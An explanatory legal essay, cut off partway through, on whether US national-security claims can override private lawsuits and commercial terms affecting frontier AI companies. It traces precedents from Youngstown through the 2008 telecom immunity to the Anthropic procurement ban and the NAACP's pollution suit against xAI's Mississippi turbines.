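# Does National Security Take Priority over Civil Suits and Commercial Limits on Frontier AI in US Law?

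## What it would mean for national security to come first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the companies and data centers that build and run them. The US military uses such models in its operations, while their developers face the same lawsuits, permit rules and contract disputes as other businesses. By 2026, US officials had begun to argue that frontier AI matters so much to defense that private suits and companies' own commercial terms should give way. The Justice Department told a federal court that a data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

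US law does not, as a general rule, put national security ahead of civil suits and commercial limits on frontier AI. No federal statute gives frontier AI priority over lawsuits or contracts. Officials who want to stop a suit or get past a contract term have to rely on a specific legal power, and those powers differ considerably in who holds them, what they cover and how closely judges review their use.

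### Five forms of override

An override is a government act that, citing national security, stops, narrows or outweighs a private lawsuit or a commercial limit. A commercial limit is a restraint that comes from business arrangements, such as a contract term, a license, a price or a supplier's conditions of use. Overrides take five forms:

- Ending a suit: in June 2026 the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss a pollution suit by the NAACP, the civil rights organization, over the gas turbines at xAI's Mississippi data center, and in October she refused.
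- Barring liability: in 2008 Congress shielded telephone companies from suits over their help with government surveillance.
- Tipping the balance against an injunction: also in 2008, the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions on Navy sonar training because the Navy's need outweighed the harm to marine mammals.
- Excluding a supplier: in March 2026 the Defense Department, now styled the Department of War, shut the AI developer Anthropic out of its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts.
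- Compelling supply: a 1948 statute let the president seize a plant whose owner failed to fill a defense order, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put such orders ahead of other business.

These acts leave the private party in different positions. When an immunity statute bars a suit, the plaintiff usually has no claim left, but a plaintiff who is refused an injunction still has one and may win a judgment. Exclusion leaves a company's commercial limits in place. Anthropic kept its usage restrictions, the terms that forbid certain uses of its product, but lost the military as a customer. Only compelled supply could, in principle, make a company deliver on terms it had rejected.

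### Acting with Congress or without it

The leading case on how far a president can act without authorization from Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman wrote in the order that nearly all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field. The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful by a vote of six to three.

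Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed the government to take over businesses in such emergencies. The president's position as commander in chief did not authorize the seizure either. Black wrote that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

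Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added an opinion that later courts have used as their working framework. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. Where Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its maximum, and anyone who attacks the act carries a heavy burden.
2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on the powers of the office alone. Jackson called this "a zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
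3. Where the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Truman's power to issue the order was at its lowest ebb because Congress had already legislated about taking industrial property. It had authorized condemnation, the seizure of plants that failed to fill obligatory government orders, and an 80-day injunction against strikes that threatened the nation's health or safety. Truman had used none of these, and his lawyers had called one route under the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Justice Tom Clark voted against the president because Truman had not followed the procedures Congress had set. If Congress had set none, Clark said, the president's power would have depended on how grave the situation was. Congress's silence can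 therefore help a president, as it did in 1981, when the Court upheld a settlement that took private claims against Iran out of American courts.

Soldiers or officials could therefore take charge of a factory lawfully under the 1948 statute, but the same act could be unlawful without it. So much depends on whether Congress has passed a relevant law and on its exact terms.

A claim for AI would probably follow the reasoning of Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent. He argued that Congress had voted $130 billion for defense and military aid since the attack in Korea, that those programs needed steel, and that the president had a duty to carry them out. Truman had also reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and invited it to overrule him. The equivalent argument for AI is that Congress pays for military AI, the military relies on a few suppliers, and the president may therefore protect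 those suppliers from interruption. Three justices accepted Vinson's reasoning about steel in the middle of a war, when the threatened shutdown covered a whole industry.

### What an executive order can do

*Youngstown* also explains why a president cannot settle the matter by signing an order. According to a House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises Congress, executive orders generally govern officials and agencies, and a president has no authority over citizens and their rights unless the Constitution or a statute grants it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2021) states more broadly that a presidential directive, whatever its title, must rest on one of the president's powers to have legal effect.

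The right to sue a polluter under the Clean Air Act comes from Congress, and the right to enforce a software license comes from contract law, most of it state law. The president could void either right by order only if a statute or the Constitution gave the president that power. Otherwise, a court could forbid officials to carry out the order, as the trial judge did in the 1952 steel seizure case. The president also cannot tell judges how to decide a case, because they do not work for the president. Judges interpret the order and rule on whether it is lawful.

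Within those bounds, an order can direct the Justice Department to take part in private lawsuits, stop agencies from buying a company's products, or invoke a power that Congress has delegated, in which case the legal force comes from the statute. According to the Service's summary, as reprinted by the legal-research site beSpacific, a later president can revoke an order, and Congress can nullify one that rests on delegated power. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or until its sunset, the date on which it lapses unless Congress renews it.

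### Injunctions and the Navy's sonar

A plaintiff with a good claim may still fail to get the remedy that matters most. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops conduct while a lawsuit is still undecided. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff who wants one must establish four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
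2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, favors the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

National security comes in mainly through the balance of equities and the public interest.

*Winter* concerned exercises off southern California in which the Navy used sonar to practice finding quiet diesel-electric submarines, in waters where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. Environmental groups sued because the Navy had not prepared the full environmental impact statement that the National Environmental Policy Act requires for federal actions with significant effects. The Navy had instead written a shorter, 293-page assessment that found no significant impact. The lower courts thought the groups were likely to win. The appeals court calculated from the Navy's own figures that the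 exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. The trial judge let the training continue under six conditions, and the Navy challenged two of them. One required crews to shut off the sonar whenever they spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in the Navy's own rule. The other required them to cut the sonar's power by 75 percent in certain water conditions.

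Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, threw out both conditions. Senior officers had explained in sworn statements how each would spoil the training, and Roberts gave their professional judgment "great deference". He reasoned that sending out a badly trained antisubmarine force would endanger the fleet, while the most serious harm to the plaintiffs would be injury to an unknown number of the animals they studied and watched.

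The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. Roberts wrote that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", and that a judge could still declare a violation or order the Navy to prepare the statement. But he also said that the same limits on sonar would be improper even if the plaintiffs won a final judgment.

The Navy had exemptions only where Congress had provided for them. The Marine Mammal Protection Act allowed the secretary of defense to exempt activities necessary for national defense, and his deputy had granted the Navy a two-year exemption with conditions. The president used a similar clause in a coastal-management law. The National Environmental Policy Act had no such clause, so the Navy turned to a White House council, which approved "alternative arrangements". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the council had no authority to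 revise the statute and that the Navy should have gone to Congress, which had earlier excused the military from preparing an environmental impact statement for low-level flight training.

An AI company could cite *Winter* against an injunction, since courts weigh the public interest whoever the defendant is. But the case would be a weaker precedent for the company than for the military. The defendant in *Winter* was the Navy, its officers described specific losses of training, and it had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. A data-center operator would probably have to show that the injunction would interrupt a specific military use, and that no other site or supplier could support that use.

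### Deference and priority

A court defers when it gives weight to the executive branch's judgment instead of deciding the matter afresh. Priority would go further, because the security interest would win once officials invoked it. In *Winter*, the justices deferred to the officers about what good training required, then weighed the competing interests themselves.

A court can owe the government deference on national security and still rule against it, as one of Anthropic's two lawsuits shows. Both suits challenged supply-chain-risk designations, formal findings that let an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own and its contractors' systems. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) agreed that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security" but ruled against it. The judge held that neither the Constitution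 nor the statute allowed sweeping penalties based mainly on the company's criticism of the administration.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was much more receptive to the government. When it refused Anthropic interim relief in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of AI procurement during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported. *Winter* used the same reasoning, except that the harm there was to whales rather than to a company's finances. Even so, the court's final ruling for the government, under a different and broader statute, depended on whether the secretary had exceeded "any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If security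 had priority, the court would have had no limits to consider.

Courts have little room to defer to the government on some questions. One is whether the Clean Air Act lets the government shut down a citizen suit, a lawsuit that a statute allows private people to bring to enforce a public law. The answer depends on what Congress enacted. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the judge in the xAI case did not consider the government's security concerns "relevant".

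### Secrets as evidence

Courts defer most to the government when the evidence itself is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security, and its modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948, a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing three civilian observers. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report, which the Air Force would not show even to the trial judge. The judge took the government's negligence as established and awarded damages. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment and sent the case back. The widows could still question the three surviving crew members, whom the government had offered as witnesses.

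Under *Reynolds*, the privilege belongs to the government, so a private company can neither claim nor waive it. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, and probes harder when the other side badly needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake, no amount of need overcomes the claim. Vinson, who wrote this opinion too, warned against leaving control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". Yet the Court upheld the Air Force's claim without any judge having read the report.

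Sometimes the loss of evidence makes a case impossible to try. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had a $4.8 billion contract to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for the Navy. They fell almost two years behind, and in 1991 the Navy terminated the contract and demanded back about $1.35 billion. The companies answered that the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. Nobody could test that defense without exposing other secret programs, so the lower courts barred it and let the government's claim go ahead.

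In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court found that unfair. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that *Reynolds* "was about the admission of evidence", whereas in this case secrecy had made the contract dispute itself impossible to judge. The Court left both sides with the money they held on the day the suit began. The government did not recover its $1.35 billion, and the contractors did not get the $1.2 billion that a trial court had awarded them.

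The state secrets privilege protects information, whatever industry a case involves. A dispute over permits for gas turbines may not involve any classified documents, but a dispute over how a model picked a military target might be impossible to try. An AI developer owed money under a classified contract might not be able to get a court to order the government to pay, as happened to the builders of the A-12.

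## Two occasions when private suits were ended: Iran claims in 1981 and telephone surveillance in 2008

The state secrets privilege ends suits one at a time, but in 1981 and 2008 the government acted to end whole groups of private suits, and the courts upheld its actions. Each time, the plaintiffs had ordinary legal claims against a defendant that the government wanted to free from litigation. These are the clearest precedents for what officials now want for AI companies.

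### The hostage agreement with Iran

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president control property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. He froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States. As the Supreme Court later recounted, the Treasury Department licensed American creditors to keep suing Iran and to obtain attachments, court orders that hold a defendant's property as security for a later judgment. The Treasury could revoke the license at any time.

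Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, sued in December 1979 for $3,436,694.30 plus interest. Its subsidiary had studied sites for a nuclear power plant until Iran's atomic energy agency ended the contract. A federal court in California attached the property of several Iranian banks.

Iran released the hostages on January 20, 1981, under an agreement that Algeria brokered. The United States promised to end all lawsuits in its courts by Americans against Iran and its state enterprises, cancel the attachments and judgments, and send the claims to binding arbitration. A new body, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, would decide any claim that the parties had not settled within six months. American banks had to give up the Iranian assets they held, with a deadline of July 19, and $1 billion of the money would go into a Bank of England account to pay the tribunal's awards.

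Two presidents carried out the promise. On January 19 Carter cancelled the interests that creditors had acquired in the frozen assets since the freeze, and ordered banks to transfer the assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On February 24 President Ronald Reagan suspended every claim that could go to the tribunal, so that it had "no legal effect" in an American court. A claim would revive if the tribunal found it had no jurisdiction. It would end for good if the tribunal rejected it, or if the tribunal made an award and the claimant was paid.

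Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case for the full amount and tried to have a sheriff in Washington State sell Iranian property to pay the judgment. On April 28 it also sued the United States and the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, arguing that the presidents had exceeded their powers. A month later the trial court, citing the orders, halted collection, cancelled the attachments and dismissed the new suit. The Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court ruled, because Iran could treat the United States as in breach if the assets were not transferred by July 19. The Court heard argument on June 24 and ruled for the government on July 2.

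### Why the Supreme Court upheld the orders

In the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), Justice William Rehnquist treated the attachments and the claims as separate problems.

The Court readily upheld Carter's cancellation of the attachments. The emergency-powers statute let the president "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer, and Rehnquist applied the plain meaning of those words. Carter had therefore acted with authorization from Congress, which is when presidential power is strongest under Justice Jackson's scheme in *Youngstown*. Rehnquist also reasoned that the frozen assets gave the president a "bargaining chip" with Iran, which creditors could have used up by attaching the assets piece by piece. The Court further held that the cancellation took no property for which the Constitution requires compensation, because the firm had known from the start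 that the Treasury could revoke the license. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed on that last point.

Suspending the claims was harder to justify, because no statute authorized a president to do it. Rehnquist found that neither statute Reagan had cited gave him this power. The emergency-powers statute covers property, and a claim exists apart from any property that secures it. The Hostage Act of 1868 lets a president use means short of war to free imprisoned citizens, but Congress passed it to address a different problem, which was that some foreign governments refused to recognize the citizenship of naturalized Americans.

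Rehnquist instead inferred that Congress had consented. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate for approval. They had made at least ten such settlements since 1952, including one with China for $80 million. A 1949 law had created a commission to divide the proceeds among the claimants, and Congress had amended it several times to fit new settlements. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian agreement without passing even a resolution against it.

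Dames & Moore objected that a 1976 statute had given federal courts jurisdiction over commercial suits against foreign states, and that Reagan's order took that jurisdiction away. Rehnquist answered that the order changed the law governing the claims and did not affect the courts' jurisdiction.

The president had also given the creditors an alternative forum, the tribunal, and the Supreme Court treated this as support for the suspension. If the suspension took the firm's property, the firm could seek compensation from the United States in the Court of Claims. The tribunal eventually awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. The agreement barred the hostages from suing Iran over their captivity, however, and the tribunal did not hear their claims. *Dames & Moore* did not settle whether that bar was lawful.

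Rehnquist limited the ruling, writing that the Court did "not decide that the President possesses plenary power to settle claims". He upheld this settlement because it was a necessary part of resolving a major dispute with another country, and because Congress had acquiesced. The second half of the ruling rests on that acquiescence, and *The President's Foreign Economic Powers After Dames & Moore v. Regan*, by Marks and Grabow, is subtitled "Legislation by Acquiescence". Someone defending an AI company would need a similar history of presidents settling Americans' claims against American companies, and no such history exists.

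### *Medellín* and the limits of a presidential memorandum

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had not told him of his right, under a treaty the United States had joined, to have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of Medellín and about 50 other Mexicans, and that American courts had to reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused, because state rules barred Medellín from filing a second challenge to his conviction.

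The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the treaties behind the judgment did not bind American courts until Congress passed a law to carry them out, and that the president could not make them binding alone. The government relied on *Dames & Moore*, but Roberts replied that the earlier case rested on a long practice of settling civil claims against foreign governments, which Congress had known about and accepted. Nobody could point to an earlier president who had ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments.

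The president in *Medellín* had a strong foreign-policy reason to act, since the United States was failing to meet an obligation that everyone agreed it had, but that reason did not give him the power he lacked. Likewise, a memorandum about AI's importance to defense would give a state judge no reason to dismiss a contract or injury claim.

### The suits against the telephone companies

In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bush had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to eavesdrop on communications without warrants, and that telephone companies had helped. Bush acknowledged a program aimed at international calls and messages involving al-Qaeda. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, filed in January 2006, customers alleged much broader surveillance, claiming that the company had given the government direct access to nearly all the traffic passing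 through its domestic facilities.

Dozens of similar suits followed. The customers alleged violations of the Constitution and federal surveillance law, and brought state-law claims such as breach of contract and invasion of privacy. Together they sought hundreds of billions of dollars. They had sued only the companies, so the government intervened, joining the suits as a party. It then asserted the state secrets privilege and asked for dismissal.

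Judge Vaughn Walker, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the suit in July 2006. He reasoned that its general subject was no longer secret because officials had already described the program in public. He let the government and AT&T appeal at once but declined to pause the case while they did. A panel that assigns related federal cases then sent him the other suits.

The companies and the government turned to Congress. In a 2007 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee warned that the litigation would probably drag on even if the government won in the end. It also thought the suits threatened future intelligence work, because companies that faced them might refuse lawful requests. The committee considered the companies' position unfair because existing law protected a company that had acted on a valid court order or an official certification, but the company could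 not prove that it had one while the government claimed that the whole question was secret. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the report at length in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009).

### How the 2008 immunity works

Congress answered in July 2008 with Title II of the FISA Amendments Act, which amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 statute on wiretapping for intelligence purposes. The provisions now stand in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*. They work as follows:

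1. The attorney general, or the deputy attorney general, certifies to the federal trial court that the defendant's case fits at least one of five grounds. Three of them cover help that the company gave under a secret intelligence court's order, a written certification under existing wiretap or records law, or a directive under specified surveillance statutes. The fourth covers the program that Bush authorized between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007. The fifth is that the company did not help at all.
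2. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the certification and the supporting documents alone, without showing them to the plaintiffs. The judge may not reveal which ground applied.
3. The plaintiffs and the company may submit relevant orders and other official documents and argue points of law, but they may not see classified information.
4. The judge must accept the certification unless "substantial evidence" does not support it. Courts use this phrase for evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion.
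5. If the certification stands, the judge must promptly dismiss the suit. The losing side can appeal.

The attorney general, not the company being sued, decides whether to use the procedure. The provisions also let defendants move such suits from state to federal court, and they bar states from investigating or penalizing a communications company over its alleged help to an intelligence agency. The attorney general must report to congressional committees every six months on how officials have used these powers.

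Only the fourth ground was new. It required that the intelligence activity was designed to detect or prevent a terrorist attack, and that the company had been told in a written request that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". A judge therefore had to decide only whether substantial evidence showed that the company had received that assurance and that the other conditions held, not whether the surveillance was lawful.

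In September 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certification and a classified one. In the public version he confirmed that the program had existed, denied that the government had run the mass collection the plaintiffs described, and certified that every claim fell under at least one ground for dismissal, without specifying which ground covered which company. Walker dismissed the claims against the companies in June 2009, writing that he had examined the filings and that Mukasey had met his burden. The law forbade Walker to explain further.

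### The constitutional challenges

The customers argued that the immunity was unconstitutional, and 33 of the suits reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), three judges unanimously upheld the law. The customers had not appealed Walker's finding that the evidence supported the certifications, so the judges did not need to look at the classified material.

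The customers' best argument was that Congress had delegated too much power to the attorney general. Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an official without giving an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The 2008 provisions listed the grounds on which the attorney general could certify, but gave no guidance on whether to do so in a particular case. In principle, an attorney general could certify for one company and leave its competitor to face trial. Walker found this troubling enough to order extra briefs, and he called it "a close question" before ruling for the government. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the argument. It reasoned that the five grounds limited the attorney general's discretion, that the Senate report made the purpose clear, and that Congress can delegate more loosely in national security because the president already has powers of his own there. The Supreme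 Court had struck down only two statutes on this theory, both in 1935.

The customers also compared the certification to the line-item veto, a power to cancel individual parts of a spending law, which the Supreme Court had struck down in 1998. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the two because the veto let a president cancel part of a statute, while an attorney general who certified a case was applying a statute as Congress had written it. Under many provisions of federal law, an official's decision gives someone else a defense.

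The plaintiffs also objected that Congress had dictated the result of pending cases. In *United States v. Klein* (1872) the Supreme Court refused to follow a law that required judges to draw a particular conclusion from a pardon. Walker held that Congress may not direct judges to find particular facts under existing law, but may change the law itself, even when the change decides a pending case. Here Congress had created a new immunity, and a judge could still reject a certification that lacked evidence.

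The customers argued that they were denied due process because Mukasey was biased and because they could not answer evidence they were not allowed to see. Mukasey had lobbied for the immunity, and his department represented the government in the case. The Ninth Circuit replied that Mukasey was not acting as a judge, since Congress had decided to grant immunity and the courts reviewed its use. The customers also knew the five possible grounds for immunity and had filed hundreds of pages of public evidence against them. The court accepted that security outweighed their interest in learning more, though it added that the government's invoking national security "does not guarantee it a free pass".

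The court's final reason was that the customers could still sue the government, which had run the program. It also revived two sets of claims against the government that Walker had wrongly dismissed. A separate group of customers argued that the immunity had taken their property. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Justia's *McMurray, et al. v. Verizon Communications Inc., et al* (2011), without deciding whether the government owed them anything.

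### Did the immunity reward lawbreaking?

The main objection to the 2008 law is that it excused companies for past conduct that may have been illegal. One outside brief argued that Congress had acted out of self-interest, after heavy lobbying and campaign contributions, to hide unlawful acts behind "a facade of judicial process". Walker answered that a court reviews the law Congress passed, not its motives. The customers warned that companies working with the executive branch would no longer have to respect the Supreme Court's rulings on warrants. Walker thought this fear largely misplaced, because the law's protection for companies that helped with Bush's program covered only activities authorized up to January 2007.

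That answer is correct about the text but does not fully address the concern. A company that receives a doubtful request in the next emergency will know that Congress protected the companies that complied in the last one. The Senate committee saw the same incentive and approved of it, at least for lawful requests. The committee's fairness argument is much stronger for some grounds than for others. A company that had a court order but could not show it to the judge clearly deserved a way to prove its defense in private. The fourth ground also protected companies that had acted only on the executive branch's assurance that its program was legal.

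The other objection is that the immunity left the legality of the surveillance undecided. The Ninth Circuit answered that people could still sue the government, but those suits have fared poorly. Several of the *Hepting* plaintiffs had sued the NSA in 2008. Walker dismissed that case in 2010 because they had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, and the Ninth Circuit revived it on the day it upheld the immunity. In 2019 the trial court ruled for the government because the plaintiffs could not prove, without secret evidence, that the NSA had collected their communications. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

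An Islamic charity and two of its lawyers got further when Walker held in 2010 that the government had wiretapped them illegally and awarded the lawyers damages. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, et al v. Barack Obama, et al* (2012) because Congress had never agreed to let people collect such damages from the government. It said the plaintiffs had faced "a moving and shrinking target", partly because the 2008 law had removed the companies as defendants. Iran's creditors lost their lawsuits but got a tribunal backed by a billion-dollar account, while the telephone customers kept a right to sue but never got a final judgment on whether the program was legal.

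### What the two precedents require

In both episodes, the government ended a defined class of claims, and an AI company's case would have to share that feature. The 1981 measure covered claims against Iran that the tribunal could hear, and the 2008 measure covered suits over help to intelligence agencies, on five listed grounds. Neither measure protected a defendant from litigation in general. AT&T, for example, still had to answer a customer who sued over a bill.

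The government also had support from Congress, through statutes for the telephone companies and the Iranian attachments, and through decades of acquiescence for the Iranian claims. Congress's role is clearest in the 2008 case, because the government first tried to end the suits without new legislation and failed before Judge Walker, then succeeded after Congress changed the law.

Judges also reviewed what officials had done, though not very closely. In 1981 the Supreme Court fully examined the president's legal authority but accepted his judgment that the settlement was necessary. In 2008 the judge had to check the attorney general's evidence under a standard that favored the attorney general.

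Part of the 2008 law could already apply to AI companies. It protects providers of remote computing services, and in 2024 Congress added most other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. A company that runs AI models in its own data centers might well qualify. If it gave an intelligence agency information under a valid directive and its customers sued, the attorney general could certify the case and end it. The law would not protect the company from neighbors who sued over exhaust from its gas turbines, because running the turbines does not count as helping an intelligence agency.

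## NAACP v. X.AI: the government's attempt to end a pollution suit

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over exhaust from gas turbines in the federal trial court for northern Mississippi (No. 3:26-cv-00074). Two months later, the Justice Department asked the court to end the suit. It had no statute like the one that protected the telephone companies, so it argued that the Clean Air Act and the Constitution already gave it the power to end the suit.

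### The turbines at Southaven

xAI, now a subsidiary of SpaceX, powered the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The data center supports xAI's Grok models. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some other builders of very large data centers also supply their own electricity rather than wait for the grid.

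Mississippi did not require air permits for the turbines. In July 2025 the state's environmental agency wrote that it understood them to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. Such turbines can run for up to 12 months. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized a rule clarifying that temporary turbines must still meet pollution controls, according to Insurance Journal's *Why the Trump Administration Is Defending Musk's xAI Data Centers in Court* (2026).

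xAI had been through a similar dispute at its first Memphis data center. It ran as many as 35 turbines there, which the NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* recounts.

The number of turbines at Southaven kept rising during the lawsuit. The NAACP's complaint counted at least 27 on April 7, 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Court filings put the number at 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In July, emails from regulators showed 59, about twice what the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By the end of that month there were 69, and the company had agreed with the state to remove them all (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary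 turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

The company plans to replace its temporary turbines with a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Mississippi approved an air permit for that plant in March and upheld it in November, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). The permanent turbines are late, and Mississippi Today reports that the state has let the company run some of the temporary ones for five more months.

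### What the NAACP alleges

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for keeping its air within federal limits, and the EPA approves it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds or modifies certain stationary sources of pollution. A federal program called prevention of significant deterioration adds a review for large new sources, which must install the best available pollution controls. A third set of rules covers hazardous pollutants, such as formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The NAACP alleges that xAI violated all three sets of rules.

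According to the complaint, the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Federal law treats a site as a major source of hazardous pollution if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde. The NAACP's later estimates, which cover more turbines, exceed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These figures are for potential emissions, so actual emissions may be lower, and the court has made no finding on them. The plant stands half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP.

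The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtains permits, to require better pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation. The penalties would go to the US Treasury. On May 6, the NAACP also asked for a preliminary injunction because xAI had kept adding turbines.

Chief Judge Debra Brown scheduled a hearing on that request for August 24. The Justice Department told her it was considering whether to take part, and she gave it until June 15 to decide.

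### The Pentagon's evidence about Grok

On June 15 the government asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP and then to dismiss the whole case with prejudice, which would stop the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the suit threatened "American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations.

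Their main evidence was a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He described Grok as one of four proprietary models able to support national-security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. He said the government's version, the Grok Gov Model, had features no other frontier model offered. During Operation Epic Fury, the first strikes on Iran in early 2026, the military used it within Maven Smart System, its software for intelligence and targeting. Stanley credited it with helping American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 different targets in 96 hours. The Pentagon uses almost two billion Grok tokens a day, roughly six million pages of text, according to Latitude Media's *Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power*.

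Stanley warned that many military tools would suffer if limits on energy or spare computing capacity, including those the NAACP had requested, prevented the Pentagon from deploying, refining and upgrading the model.

The declaration is strong evidence that the military relies on Grok, but much weaker evidence that it needs the Southaven turbines. The passages the Justice Department quoted do not identify the data center where the government's version runs, and software on classified networks normally runs on separate, specially approved machines. Two billion tokens a day is about 23,000 a second, which probably takes only a small fraction of the capacity of a data center that draws more than a gigawatt. By Stanley's own count of suitable models, the Pentagon also has at least two alternatives for its classified networks, though they may lack some of Grok's features.

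Stanley's concern about future versions of Grok is more plausible. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, and a company that lost hundreds of megawatts would probably train its next model more slowly. But xAI has two other data centers in the Memphis area, and in the quoted passages Stanley did not try to measure the shortage his warning depends on. A judge could accept everything he said about Grok and still not know how stopping half the turbines would affect the military.

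The government also filed a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who wrote that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". According to DeSoto County News, he cited xAI's $20 billion investment in the state, the jobs it would create and its benefits for other electricity customers.

### The argument for a right to dismiss

After setting out the security concerns, the Justice Department told the court that its reasons for opposing the suit "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case". Under its theory, the government could end the suit simply by deciding to, and a judge could not review its reasons.

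The first part of the theory is procedural. The Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time", and an intervenor has the same status as an original party. Federal rules let a plaintiff drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for judgment without a trial. xAI had done neither. The Justice Department therefore claimed that it could drop the case as a plaintiff, including the NAACP's claims.

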